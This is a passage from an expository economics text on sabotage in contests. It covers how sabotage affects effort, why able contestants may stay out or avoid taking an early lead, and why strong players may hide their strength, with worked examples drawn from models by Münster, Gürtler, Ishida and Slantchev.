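In Münster's model, being a target of sabotage does not by itself make a contestant work less. Surveys of the field, however, often treat reduced effort as a direct consequence of sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler write that contestants who anticipate sabotage lower their productive effort, and Amegashie's 2013 overview lists Münster's model among those that predict this.

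### Damage that subtracts a fixed amount

In Münster's model, sabotage subtracts from a contestant's output but doesn't change φ′(x), the extra output from a little more effort. In the worked example with a prize of 360, A produces 12 units and loses 7 to sabotage. A thirteenth unit would raise A's output after sabotage from 5 to 6, the same one-unit gain as going from 12 to 13 without sabotage.

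Sabotage can still affect effort through g, the amount by which another unit of output raises the chance of winning, because g depends on how close the race is. When sabotage has equalized everyone's chances, the gaps between contestants are zero, and g is the same however much damage it took to close them. A would still produce 12 units after losing either 7 or 10 to sabotage, as long as the chances ended up equal.

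Sabotage changes the gaps between contestants, so it may also change their effort. With the example's Gumbel noise, output raises a contestant's chance of winning, p, at a rate of p(1 − p)/β per unit, which is highest when p is 50 percent. Sabotage therefore raises a contestant's effort if it moves p closer to 50 percent and lowers it if it moves p further away. The table compares equilibria with and without sabotage when the weaker contestants' costs are double those of the able ones.

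| | Effort without sabotage | Effort with sabotage | Chance of winning without sabotage | Chance of winning with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two able contestants: A and B, each | 13.4 | 12 | 46% | 33% |
| Their weaker rival, C | 2.1 | 6 | 8% | 33% |
| One able contestant: A | 12.4 | 13.5 | 64% | 52% |
| A's weaker rivals, B and C, each | 4.0 | 4.9 | 18% | 24% |

When there are two able contestants, the possibility of sabotage makes each of them work about 10 percent less. But a lone favorite works about 8 percent more, even though both rivals aim all their sabotage at it. The favorite can no longer count on winning, so an extra unit of output is worth more to it.

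A and B work less in the first contest, but not to avoid attack. Holding back for that reason would be useless in a single round, because everyone chooses at the same time. Rivals base their sabotage on how hard they expect A to work, so they would attack just as much if A secretly worked less. Working less can deter sabotage only if rivals see the standings before they attack, as they do in a multi-round contest.

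### Damage that removes a share of output

Deleting one of the victim's finished files does additive damage, while corrupting three of every ten files the victim produces does multiplicative damage. Multiplicative damage reduces both the victim's output and the return on each further unit of effort, in this case by 30 percent.

Suppose three contestants all have A's low costs, and sabotage destroys 30 percent of everyone's output. Each still wins a third of the time, but another unit of effort now adds only 0.7 units of output. Each therefore produces 8.4 units before damage instead of 12. Expecting sabotage reduces effort here even though nobody is targeted more than anyone else.

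The result changes if a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total output, as in the textbook contest between two contestants. Only the ratio of their outputs then matters, so if both lose 30 percent, neither has a reason to change its effort. If damage counts as a loss of strength, the spending formula for unequal contestants, τ/(1 + τ)² of the prize with τ as the ratio of their strengths, gives the following results:

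| Who loses 30 percent | Ratio of strengths | Each contestant's spending, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with a favorite twice as able | 2 | 22.2% |
| Both contestants | 2 | 22.2% |
| Only the favorite | 1.4 | 24.3% |
| Only the underdog | 2.86 | 19.2% |

A favorite that loses 30 percent of its output to sabotage puts in more effort, because the sabotage makes the contest closer. Its output after the damage still falls by 23 percent. If the underdog is sabotaged instead, both contestants put in less effort.

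The two kinds of contest differ in how luck works. In the three-person example, luck adds or subtracts units of output, and sabotage doesn't shrink it. Less work survives, so the outcome depends more on luck, and extra work does less to improve the chance of winning. In the textbook contest, luck in effect multiplies output, so damage shrinks the effects of work and luck in the same proportion. Multiplicative damage then behaves like additive damage, since losing 30 percent of output subtracts a fixed amount from its logarithm. Giebe and Gürtler (2026) prove a more general result of this kind about skill, showing that many contests, including ones in which skill multiplies effort, are strategically equivalent to the standard additive tournament.

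Liu and colleagues analyze a contest in which two people choose both how much to work and how much to sabotage, and damage is multiplicative. They show that it is equivalent to a textbook contest with a more complicated cost of effort, and that it has exactly one equilibrium in which neither contestant randomizes. If the workers are equally able and sabotage is costly or ineffective enough, an employer can choose a gap between the winner's and the loser's pay that produces the efficient amount of effort, at which one more unit would cost a worker as much as it is worth to the firm. In that case, the possibility of sabotage need not reduce effort. When the employer cannot get the efficient amount, the best pay gap shrinks as sabotage becomes more effective. Effort may then fall because the prize is smaller, even if fear of attack has no effect of its own.

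### Sabotage that makes work harder

Sabotage can also make work harder. Amegashie's overview repeats a story about an office worker who won a promotion after breaking into the messaging system, sabotaging the group's software and altering colleagues' calendars. Such tricks make every task take longer for the victims.

*Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* (Minchuk, 2020) compares sabotage that raises the victim's cost of additional effort with sabotage that directly lowers the victim's chance of winning. In a contest between two equals, only the first kind changes how much they work. Minchuk concludes that an organizer who wants to protect productive effort needs to monitor only that kind. This may not hold for unequal contestants, whose effort can change when sabotage makes the contest closer or more lopsided.

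Sabotage can reduce its victims' effort without reducing what they spend. In the textbook contest between two equal contestants, each spends a quarter of the prize whatever a unit of effort costs. If sabotage raises that cost by 25 percent for both, each spends the same amount but does 20 percent less work.

*Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) models identical contestants who first sabotage one another, which raises the cost of effort, and then choose how much to work. When the prize is small, nobody commits sabotage, and a larger prize brings more effort. Above a certain prize, effort stops rising and only sabotage grows. The textbook contest suggests how this can happen. Doubling the prize would normally double effort, but if the contestants respond with sabotage that doubles the cost of effort, effort stays the same.

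*Sabotage in team contests* finds that without sabotage, some members of each team leave the work to their teammates. This free-riding is no longer a concern when sabotage is possible, and the discouraging effect of sabotage disappears for some players.

### Why the ablest may stay out

Even if sabotage does not reduce effort, it can make a contest not worth entering. In the example with two able contestants, everyone has a one in three chance of winning 360, worth 120. A and B each spend 72 on productive effort and 18 on sabotage, so each has an expected payoff of 30. C spends 36 on effort and 9 on sabotage, and expects 75. Without sabotage, A and B would each expect 75 and C only 26.

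Ability lowers the payoff here because abler contestants work more without gaining a better chance of winning. Let k be 1 for A and B and 2 for C. Each contestant increases productive effort x until kx = 12, which reduces its payoff by kx²/2 = 72/k. The same amount of work would reduce C's payoff twice as much as A's, but C does only half as much work, so its total reduction is 36, compared with 72 for A.

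Münster gives a general condition for this. Let ρ(x) = C′(x)/φ′(x), which is the cost of producing one more unit of output for a contestant with k = 1. When everyone has the same chance of winning, higher productive ability lowers the payoff if

C(x)/C′(x) < ρ(x)/ρ′(x)

Greater ability lowers the cost of each unit of effort, but it also leads the contestant to exert more effort. The condition holds when the extra effort raises total cost by more than the lower unit cost reduces it. If each unit of effort yields one unit of output, the cost function must be log-concave, meaning that C′(x)/C(x) falls as effort rises.

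| Cost of effort, C(x) | Effect of higher ability on payoff |
|---|---|
| x², or any other power of x that makes extra effort increasingly costly | Lowers it |
| e^x | None |
| e^(e^x) | Raises it |

With the cost e^x, contestants adjust their effort so that their total cost is the same whatever their ability. With e^(e^x), the cost rises so steeply that abler contestants work only slightly more and keep part of the benefit of their ability. (Münster states this last case the wrong way round, but the formula gives the result in the table.) Skill at sabotage also lowers a contestant's payoff if the cost of sabotage is log-concave.

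Suppose each of the three could instead take a job worth 50. If each expects the other two to compete, A and B are better off taking the job, while C is better off competing. An employer could keep A and B by paying everyone 20 to take part, but C would also receive the 20 despite being willing to compete without it.

Münster warns that only the least able might enter, so one of them would be certain to win. Whether this happens depends on who remains after an able contestant leaves. If A takes the job and nobody replaces A, B wins 79 percent of the time against C and expects about 206. A and B therefore each want the other to leave. If someone just like C replaces A, B still expects 74, which is better than the job. All the able people stay out only if the difference in ability is smaller. When the rivals' costs are only 1.6 times B's, sabotage can still equalize everyone's chances, so B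 expects 30 and each rival 64. B then takes the job even though no other able person is competing.

Münster also concludes that contestants have little incentive to invest in their skills if they foresee that rivals will respond with sabotage. Suppose C took a free course that brought its costs down to A's level, and its rivals knew about it. They would then sabotage C as much as they sabotage one another, and C's expected payoff would fall from 75 to 30.

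Chowdhury and Gürtler think that when the ablest contestants stay out, the harm is greatest where society depends on their work, as in a patent race whose results also benefit outsiders. In an overview, Amegashie sees anecdotal evidence that able people stay out of politics in countries where insults and character assassination dominate it, so those who enter have poorer alternatives.

### When less effort is a gain

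Less effort is a loss if the effort would have been useful, but in some contests effort mainly moves a prize from one person to another. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of an employee who seeks a promotion by pestering or bribing the boss. If colleagues respond with sabotage and the employee gives up, the firm gains. They also count exposing a politician's lies as useful sabotage, because it informs voters and makes lying less rewarding. But wasteful effort is not always easy to identify. Amegashie's overview cites economists who argue that lobbying can give decision makers valuable information.

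Even if productive effort is pure waste, sabotage reduces total waste only if it lowers spending on productive effort by more than the contestants spend on sabotage. In the example with two able contestants, the possibility of sabotage reduces total spending on productive effort only from 184 to 180, while the contestants spend another 45 on sabotage. Their combined spending is 62.5 percent of the prize's value, compared with 51 percent without sabotage. If the output is useful, the loss is larger still, because only 15 units survive, compared with 29 when sabotage is impossible. Konrad finds that in lobbying contests, sabotage may increase both lobbying effort and the share of the prize that the contestants use up.

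## Why a contestant may avoid taking the lead

Holding back can deter sabotage only in a multi-round contest, where rivals see the standings before they attack. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) analyzes such a contest with three players and two rounds. In one equilibrium, nobody works in the first round, even though working is no burden to the players.

### The rules

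A, B and C compete for one prize over two rounds. In each round, a player can work to move one step forward, and it can also sabotage one of its two rivals to move that rival one step back. All three choose at the same time, and they see everyone's position before the second round. Whoever is furthest ahead at the end wins the prize, and players tied for first have an equal chance of getting it.

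In Gürtler and Münster's model, work is free, and a player works unless doing so would leave them strictly worse off. The cost of effort therefore cannot explain why a player stays idle. Nor can ordinary discouragement, if the players are equally able and start level. Sabotage costs k, which must be less than an eighteenth of the prize. The examples below use a prize of 120 and a k of 6, just under the limit of 6.67.

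Solving such a game starts with the final round. What each player can expect from every possible standing before that round determines which standings a player would want to bring about in the first round.

### The final round

Everyone works in the final round, because an extra step forward can no longer provoke sabotage. The players only have to decide whom to sabotage, if anyone.

Suppose A begins the round one step ahead of B and C, who are tied. If B and C both attack A, A finishes one step behind them. B and C then have equal chances of winning, so each expects 60 minus the 6 it spent on sabotage, or 54. A gets nothing and can't prevent this, because if it attacks B, C wins alone. Neither B nor C gains by leaving the attack to the other. If only C attacked A, all three would tie, and B would expect 40 instead of 54.

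If all three players start the round tied, in one equilibrium A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. They finish tied, and each expects 40 minus the 6 that an attack costs, or 34. A player who skipped the attack to save the 6 would leave the intended victim a step ahead and lose.

A bigger lead is much safer. If A begins two steps ahead of two tied rivals, their joint attack only brings it level with them. A also attacks one of them and ties with the other, so it expects 54, while B and C expect 24 each. If A begins three steps ahead, it is beyond reach, meaning that its rivals' combined sabotage cannot change who wins, so neither attacks.

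The table gives the expected payoffs in every case, including the cost of any sabotage in the final round.

| Standing before the final round | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All level | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Two tied leaders, third one step behind | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Two tied leaders, third two or more steps behind | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Leader one step ahead of two tied rivals | 0 | 54 | 54 |
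| One step between first and second, one between second and third | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| One step between first and second, two or more between second and third | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader two steps ahead of two tied rivals | 54 | 24 | 24 |
| Leader two steps ahead of second, third further behind | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Leader three or more steps ahead | 120 | 0 | 0 |

A small lead over two tied rivals is therefore worse than no lead. Sharing the lead is also bad if the third player is only one step behind. The two leaders attack each other and both fall to the third player's level, and the third player then knocks one of them out of contention. The third player wins half the time, and each leader wins a quarter of the time.

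The danger of a one-step lead depends on how close the rivals are to each other. The leader's expected payoff is zero if the rivals are tied, 34 if they are one step apart, and 114 if they are two or more steps apart. In the last case, the third player cannot win and gives up, so the leader can guarantee a win by attacking the one remaining opponent. A leader who is two steps ahead of the second player and further ahead of the third is also safe. A joint attack would bring the leader level with the second player, but the third player would still lose and so has no reason to take part.

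The payoff for a leader two steps ahead of two tied rivals is less certain than it appears in the table. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody sabotages anyone, because neither rival can catch the leader alone, and the leader gets the full 120. Gürtler and Münster set this equilibrium aside because both rivals would gain by agreeing to sabotage the leader.

### Why nobody works in the first round

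Now suppose that the players start level and that B and C do nothing in the first round. A has four options:

| A's choice in the first round | Standing before the final round | A's total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All level | 34 |
| Work | A one step ahead of two tied rivals | 0 |
| Sabotage B | A and C tied, B one step behind | 24 − 6 = 18 |
| Work and sabotage B | A first, C one step behind, B another step behind | 34 − 6 = 28 |

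A, B and C each do best to do nothing, so doing nothing is an equilibrium. A player who works takes the lead, and both rivals attack it in the final round. The players are holding back in the strict sense, since each would work if its rivals could not respond with sabotage.

If sabotage were impossible, or cost more than a third of the prize, each of the three players would work in both rounds, and together they would move six steps forward. In this equilibrium, they work only in the final round, and sabotage cancels the three steps they take. All six steps of output are therefore lost, half because the players never do the work and half because they destroy it. The players lose much less, since each expects a payoff of 34 instead of 40.

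### An equilibrium in which everyone works

In one of the model's other equilibria, all three players work in the first round. They remain level, so each again expects 34, but they have produced three more steps of output.

This seems to conflict with the table of final-round payoffs. If A and B work while C stays idle, C begins the final round one step behind two tied leaders. That position is worth 54, so C should prefer to stay idle. But the 54 depends on A and B attacking each other, which is only one of the possible equilibria from that position. Sabotaging one player benefits both of the others, so the players must coordinate on who attacks whom, and they can do so in several ways.

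For example, C could attack A, A could attack B, and B could choose at random between attacking A and attacking C. B then wins half the time, and A and C each win a quarter of the time. C's payoff falls to 24, less than the 34 it would have had by working, so C chooses to work if it expects this outcome.

C might instead stay idle and attack A in the first round, leaving B one step ahead of A and C, who are tied. According to the table, C's expected payoff would then be 54 minus the 6 it has already spent, or 48. But here too there is another equilibrium, in which B often attacks C in the final round and C's total payoff can be as low as 6.

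Gürtler and Münster think the equilibrium in which everyone works is less plausible, because players will naturally attack whoever is ahead. In the example, B sometimes attacks C, although A is a step ahead of C. This makes sense only if B is confident that the other attacks will wipe out A's lead over C. If players always attack a rival who is ahead, A and B attack each other and C gains by staying idle, so everyone working is no longer an equilibrium.

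This is a reasonable guess about people who cannot coordinate in advance, but the mathematics does not prove it. A group that habitually sabotaged slackers could keep everyone working. Each player also expects 34 in both equilibria, so none has a reason to prefer one over the other. The model therefore shows only that fear of sabotage can stop all early work.

### Four conditions

The equilibrium in which nobody works also depends on four assumptions that Gürtler and Münster identify.

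There must be a single prize. Under a scheme favored by Jack Welch, the former chief executive of General Electric, the worst performers instead lose their jobs and everyone else stays. Employees may then attack those who are behind, as in the single-round contests that Huang and colleagues studied.

Suppose the top two players in the three-person contest each receive 60 and the last receives nothing. If A begins the final round one step ahead of B and C, who are tied, then in one equilibrium B and C attack each other and leave A alone, so A is certain to get 60. If nobody works in the first round, the players can expect no more than 40 each on average, so at least one of them would gain by working and taking the lead.

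Avoiding the lead also makes sense only with at least three players. Gürtler and Münster find that two players both work and sabotage each other in both rounds. Staying level offers no protection, because each player is the other's only possible target. In the numerical example, a player who starts the final round one step ahead of a single opponent expects a payoff of 114, compared with 54 if they are level, while the same lead is worth nothing against two tied rivals.

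Doing nothing is an equilibrium only if no player can get out of the others' reach in the first round. If working moved a player three steps forward instead of one, A could work while the others stayed idle and then win for certain. A would get 120 instead of 34, so it would no longer choose to stay idle. The more easily rivals can damage a leader, the harder it is for the leader to get out of reach.

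A lead can be worth taking even if it is not completely safe. If work moved players two steps in the first round and one in the second, A could expect 54 by working alone. Its rivals would still attack, but A would be better off than if it had stayed level. A player has reason not to work when the lead it would gain is large enough to attract attacks but too small to survive them.

Finally, the players must be able to see the standings between rounds. Suppose A has secretly moved one step forward, but the other players believe that nobody has worked. In the final round, the players attack one another in a circle, as they would if they were level. Each suffers one attack, so A finishes a step ahead and gets 120 minus 6, or 114. If the others had seen A's lead, it would have been worth nothing.

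When standings are hidden, each player wants to work in the first round. All of them therefore work, end up level and expect 34 each, the same as if none had worked, but the organizer gets three more steps of output. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, recommend hiding standings as a remedy. If leading early attracts extra sabotage, an employer can prevent it by keeping interim results from the workers. The employer controls this information, but a contestant who wants to hide its own lead may not be able to.

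### More players and more rounds

Gürtler and Münster extend the result to contests with three or more players and two or more rounds. Players can choose any amount of effort and sabotage, rather than moving in whole steps. They may also differ in ability and can sabotage several rivals at once. Each player's final output is its starting position plus all its effort, minus all the sabotage it has received, plus luck. As in Münster's single-round model, luck has a log-concave distribution and the cost of sabotage depends only on its total amount.

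The argument again begins with the final round. Gürtler and Münster assume that every player sabotages every rival in that round, whatever happened earlier, except after choices that would have been prohibitively costly. As in the single-round model, this sabotage makes everyone equally likely to win, even if someone has built up a lead, because rivals direct more of their sabotage at the leader.

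An early lead does not save the leader any effort in the final round either. With n players and a prize of V, final-round choices satisfy

V × g = cost of one more unit of effort

V × g ÷ (n − 1) = cost of one more unit of sabotage

where g is the amount by which one more unit of output raises the chance of winning. Because everyone's chances are equal, g depends only on luck and the number of players. The earlier standings do not appear in either equation, so they affect whom a player sabotages but not how much it works or how much sabotage it commits in total.

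Work in the second-to-last round therefore doesn't raise the player's chance of winning or reduce the effort it needs later, and neither does sabotage. Both take effort, so nobody does either in that round. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so in every equilibrium of this version, nobody works or commits sabotage until the final round.

To see what happens to a lead, treat the earlier worked example with a prize of 360 as the final round, and suppose A enters it 2 units ahead:

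| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead from earlier work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Final-round effort | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage received without A's lead | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Sabotage received with A's lead | 8.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected net output | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Chance of winning | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each player's net output rises from 5 to 5.7, so A's 2 extra units are divided equally among all three. B and C benefit because each directs more sabotage at A and has less left for the other.

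But this leveling works only for small leads. As A's lead grows, the others can keep pace only if they suffer less and less sabotage. Once the lead reaches 3 units, nobody sabotages C any more, so no sabotage is left to redirect from C to A. Any further lead makes A more likely to win than the others.

If early work cost the same as work in the final round, a lead of 3 units would cost A only 4.5. A lead of 4.5 units would cost about 10 and give A about a 44 percent chance of winning, worth about 158. A would also work and sabotage slightly more in the final round, bringing its total costs to about 121. That leaves about 37, compared with 30 if A did no work in the first round, so A would work in the first round. The general result doesn't apply to this example because it covers cases where a lead that large is impossible or prohibitively costly.

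The assumption that no one can get beyond reach is therefore stricter in this version than its name suggests. A player can benefit from a lead as soon as its rivals can no longer level everyone's chances, long before the lead becomes untouchable. Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens when contestants can get beyond reach, but only with great effort. Many real contests are probably like this, and a contestant may have to choose between staying level and making the effort needed for a large lead.

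### When the leaders attack the underdog first

If players do not start level, they may have reason to work from the beginning and to sabotage the weakest player. An example is the earlier three-player contest with two rounds, changed so that A and B start one step ahead of C.

A and B know that if this standing lasted until the final round, they would attack each other and each would expect 24, while C would expect 54. If they could first push C one more step back, C would give up, and A and B would each expect 54. Both leaders therefore benefit from attacking C early.

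One attack may be enough, so each leader would like the other to pay for it. In the equilibrium that Gürtler and Münster find, A and B each attack C with the same probability:

x = ½ + √(¼ − k ÷ (2(V/3 − k)))

where V is the prize. With a prize of 120 and k of 6, this is about 90 percent. C attacks each leader about 8 percent of the time and otherwise attacks nobody. All three players work.

In the first round, sabotage pushes C back 1.8 steps on average and each leader less than a tenth of a step. C's expected total payoff is only about 0.5, compared with about 48 for each leader. The targeting claim therefore fails in the first round of this contest, although the leaders attack C because of the threat it would pose in the final round.

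Being one step behind two tied leaders is worth 54 to C with one round left, but almost nothing with two rounds left. In a three-round contest, a player who tried to avoid sabotage by staying idle in the first round while the other two worked would be in C's position with two rounds left. Its rivals would have time to eliminate it before they had to turn on each other.

The version with many players and rounds leaves out this danger because it assumes that everyone stays in contention until the end. Gürtler and Münster could not extend their result about the underdog to that version because the mathematics becomes intractable once some players drop out. They also solve the two-round contest only for cases where all players start level or one starts a step behind two tied leaders. Their results therefore don't establish how a contestant should behave in a long race where rivals can eliminate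 those who fall behind and gang up on those who get ahead.

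## Hiding strength and displaying it

In Gürtler and Münster's two-round contest, a one-step lead over two tied rivals is worth 114 if they don't see it and nothing if they do, while staying level is worth 34. A player would therefore take the step and hide it if hiding it reduced the payoff by less than 80, and would hold back if the reduction were larger. The hidden lead is worth 114 only while the rivals suspect nothing. If all three work in secret and know it, nobody gets ahead and each has given up part of the payoff to hide the work.

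When rivals can see a contestant's results but not its ability, a strong contestant can hide its ability only by producing less than it could.

### Working less to look less able

*Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2012) models two workers who compete for one prize in each of two periods. Each is either strong or weak and doesn't know which the other is. In each period, a worker has time either to work or to sabotage the other, and may do neither. Each worker sees exactly what the other produces, but the boss sees only a noisy ranking.

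Sabotage cancels the victim's effort, so it does more damage to a strong worker, whose effort adds more output. Suppose a strong worker produces 44 units by working and 22 by doing nothing, while a weak one produces 22 by working and 10 by doing nothing. Work costs 10 and sabotage costs 12. A worker with a lead of 12 units wins 70 percent of the time, rising to 85 percent with a lead of 22 and 95 percent with a lead of 34. One worker in ten is strong, and the prizes are 60 in the first period and 100 in the second.

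In the second period, a weak worker who faces a strong one wins 5 percent of the time by doing nothing, 15 percent by working and 30 percent by sabotage, so sabotage is the best choice. Against another weak worker, work is the better choice because it gives the same even chance of winning as sabotage and takes less effort. A weak worker who doesn't know whether the other is strong chooses sabotage if the probability of that is above about 13 percent.

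If strong workers do nothing in the first period and weak ones work, everyone produces 22 and nobody learns anything. The weak still think that the other worker has a 10 percent chance of being strong, so they work in the second period too. A strong worker who deviates and works in the first period gets a different result:

| | Does nothing at first | Works at first |
|---|---|---|
| First-period output | 22 | 44 |
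| First-period chance of winning | 50% | 85% |
| First-period cost | 0 | 10 |
| Second-period chance against a weak rival | 85% | 70% |

Working raises the expected first-period winnings by 35 percent of 60, or 21, for a net gain of 11. But nine times in ten the rival is weak and will respond with sabotage. The expected loss is 0.9 × 15 percent × 100, or 13.5, so the strong worker does better to imitate the weak. In general, imitation pays if

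c + (1 − θ) × [G(h − m) − G(m − l)] × w₂ > [G(h − m) − G(0)] × w₁

In this condition, c is the cost of work, θ is the probability that the rival is strong, and w₁ and w₂ are the prizes. G is the chance of winning for a given lead in output, and h, m and l are the output levels 44, 22 and 10. The left side is the gain from imitation, through less effort and less sabotage later, and the right side is the loss in first-period winnings.

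Ishida compares this to the ratchet effect, in which people underperform because good results now would bring harder conditions later. A factory manager who beats this year's quota, for example, may get a higher one next year.

Ishida's result needs only two contestants. In Gürtler and Münster's model, by contrast, the two players work in both rounds. They can work and sabotage at the same time, and each attacks the other in any case. In Ishida's model, a strong worker's early output determines whether the rival attacks at all.

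Nobody sabotages anyone in this equilibrium, but the firm still loses a period of its best workers' effort. Fear of sabotage can therefore reduce effort even when no sabotage occurs.

A strong worker would pay up to 11 to hide first-period output from the rival. For this to work, the boss would also have to keep the first winner's name secret until the end. If weak workers knew that strong ones were working in secret, a first-period win would raise their estimate of the chance that the winner is strong from 10 to 16 percent, which is enough to provoke sabotage.

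### Two ways to set the prizes

Ishida shows that no pair of prizes can get everyone to work in both periods. If everyone works in the first period, their output reveals their ability, and some weak workers learn they face a strong one. In the example, such a worker would need a second prize of at least 100 to prefer work to doing nothing, but sabotage is more profitable than work at any prize above about 13.

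An employer can avoid sabotage by making the second prize small, which Ishida calls a fast track because early winners get most of the money. In the example, the prizes would be about 53 and 40. With a second prize of 40, sabotaging a strong worker gains 10 and costs 12, so the strong can safely work in both periods, though the weak give up in the second.

Under late selection, the second prize is the larger one. Strong workers then hide their strength by not working in the first period, which protects their chances in the second, when everyone works. Ishida's formula gives a second prize that is slightly too small for this. The proof in the paper's first version, *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006), treats the weak rival of an undetected strong worker as idle in the second period, although that rival is working, and so overstates what the strong worker loses by revealing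 strength. With a first prize of 50, the smallest that gets weak workers to work, the formula gives a second prize of 52.6, but strong workers hide their strength only if the second prize is above 55.6.

Late selection also fails if strong workers are too common. In the example, once they make up more than about 21 percent of the workforce, any second prize large enough to make them hide their strength would also lead weak workers to sabotage rivals they only suspect of being strong.

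Ishida expects fast tracks in industries such as software and fashion, where a few outstanding people matter most, and late selection in industries such as car manufacturing, where every task has to go well. The 2006 version links late selection to Japanese firms that did not differentiate between employees for 10 to 15 years, and to the saying "a tall tree catches much wind". Ishida does not test this interpretation, and also mentions other explanations for late promotion, such as firms' reluctance to reveal their best people to competing employers.

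### Damaging oneself

In the model in *Rational self-sabotage* (Gürtler and Münster, 2013), contestants may go further than doing nothing early in the contest by helping their rivals and even damaging their own output. This result depends on the assumption that sabotage hurts its victims directly as well as lowering their output. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, it also requires that no contestant gains an insurmountable lead before the final round.

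In the earlier example with a prize of 360, rivals responded to A's 2-unit lead with 1.3 more units of sabotage, which brought A's chance of winning back to one in three. The lead neither helped nor harmed A, so A had nothing to gain by destroying some of its output or giving some to a rival. Now suppose that each unit of sabotage also causes A pain equivalent to losing 3. If A destroys one unit of its own output in advance, it later suffers two thirds of a unit less sabotage, which spares it pain worth 2. If it gives one unit to a single rival, it suffers a third of a unit less, which spares it pain worth 1. A will do either if it costs less than the pain it spares.

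In the contest where players move in whole steps, self-sabotage could benefit a player even without pain, although the rules don't allow it. A player who fell one step behind while the others stayed idle would expect 54 instead of 34, because the two leaders would attack each other.

The assumption that sabotage causes its victim pain is plausible for an employee whose colleagues bully them. Firms don't feel pain, but an attack can leave a firm with repair bills or lost customers whether or not it wins the contest, and these costs would have the same effect in the model.

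### Hiding strength before a war

A contestant may also hide its strength to keep rivals from preparing. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea. China wanted to stop them and secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country. The soldiers camouflaged themselves by day and had orders to stand motionless if an aircraft appeared. American commanders thought they faced no more than about 70,000, and the offensive they launched on November 24 collapsed under a mass Chinese counterattack. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China did not show its troops, when doing so might have deterred the Americans without a battle.

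In Slantchev's model, a state, which may be strong or weak, demands a share of something in dispute. The opponent either accepts or goes to war, and it can pay to arm itself further before fighting. The extra arms are worth the cost only against a strong state. A strong state therefore wants to look strong while it bargains but weak if it has to fight.

Suppose a strong state wins 80 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 60 percent against a prepared one, while a weak state wins 40 percent against an unprepared opponent and 35 percent against a prepared one. Arming costs the opponent 10 percent of the value in dispute, and war costs each side another 2 percent. Arming improves the opponent's chances by 20 points against a strong state and 5 against a weak one, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the state is strong is above one third.

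If the opponent initially thinks that strength and weakness are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which weak states always make a low demand and strong states make the same low demand half the time:

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Share demanded | 55% | 72% |
| Chance that the opponent refuses and fights | 25% | 79% |
| Opponent in the war | Unprepared | Prepared |
| Strong state's expected payoff | 61% | 61% |

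A strong state that feigns weakness by making a low demand accepts a worse settlement in return for a lower risk of war and an unprepared enemy if war comes. It can't do this more than half the time. After a low demand, the opponent thinks there is exactly a one in three chance that the state is strong, and the opponent would arm if the state feigned weakness any more often.

Because of this limit, strong states can feign weakness less often as surprise becomes more valuable. If a strong state won 90 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent, the opponent would arm whenever it thought the chance of facing a strong state was above one in five. Strong states could then feign weakness only a quarter of the time.

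Slantchev thinks the same logic may explain secret defensive alliances, which cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about them but may leave it unprepared. The logic also suggests that democracies may be at a disadvantage in a crisis, because open debate makes it harder for their leaders to hide their resolve. For Korea, the model gives only a possible motive, and Slantchev allows that war may already have been unavoidable by November.

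### When visible strength discourages a rival

Slantchev also analyzes war as a textbook contest, in which a stronger side gets more fighting effort from each unit it spends, and proves that a strong side does worse the more its opponent believes it is strong. Slantchev names this result after Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese strategist who advised feigning weakness. But the proof assumes that the opponent is fairly strong too, with a strength above the square root of the product of the two strengths that the other side might have. Below that level, the result reverses.

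Suppose a contestant's strength is either 1 or 4, which puts the dividing line at 2. The table shows what happens when its strength is really 4. All amounts are shares of the prize.

| | Rival of strength 3 | Rival of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's spending if it believes the contestant is weak | 19% | 25% |
| Rival's spending if it knows the contestant is strong | 24% | 16% |
| Strong contestant's payoff if the rival believes it is weak | 39% | 56% |
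| Strong contestant's payoff if the rival knows its strength | 33% | 64% |

A rival tries hardest against an opponent of equal strength. The rival of strength 3 would try less hard against a contestant it thinks is weak, so a strong contestant gains by hiding its strength. The rival of strength 1 sees a weak contestant as its equal and a strong one as nearly unbeatable, so a strong contestant gains by showing its strength.

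The main result of *Showing Off or Laying Low?* (Denter, Morgan and Sisak, 2022) fits this. The paper studies a newcomer that can spend resources to reveal its talent to an established competitor before a contest. In equilibrium, only exceptionally talented newcomers do so. Both sides benefit, because the established competitor stops wasting effort on a contest it is likely to lose. In the example, the rival of strength 1 expects to break even if it mistakes the strong contestant for a weak one, and to gain 4 percent of the prize if it knows the truth.

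An organizer can lose out when contestants spend less. In the same example, total spending falls from 44 to 32 percent of the prize when the rival knows the truth. The 2018 version of *Showing Off or Laying Low?* finds that social norms against showing off raise total effort but make it harder to select the most talented. So such norms make sense only where effort is the main concern.

A contestant can also display effort instead of ability. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (1987) that a favorite who can commit to its effort before the underdog chooses will commit to more than it would otherwise exert, while an underdog who can commit first will commit to less. If both choose at the same time, a favorite twice as able as its rival can expect a net gain of 44 percent of the prize. If the favorite first commits to effort worth half the prize, the rival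 can no longer gain by exerting any effort, so the favorite wins for certain and has a net gain of half the prize.

This commitment works only if the rival sees it. A favorite whose effort is visible therefore has a reason to work harder if rivals can respond only by giving up, but a reason to hold back if they can respond with sabotage.

### Deterring attack and attracting support

Contestants who show their strength may discourage rivals from sabotage as well as from working hard, because a rival with little chance of winning gains less from doing damage. This is most useful against a single rival. When there are several, they can also see whom to attack, and together they may succeed where each alone would fail. Showing strength is safer for a contestant who is so far ahead that rivals would gain nothing by attacking.

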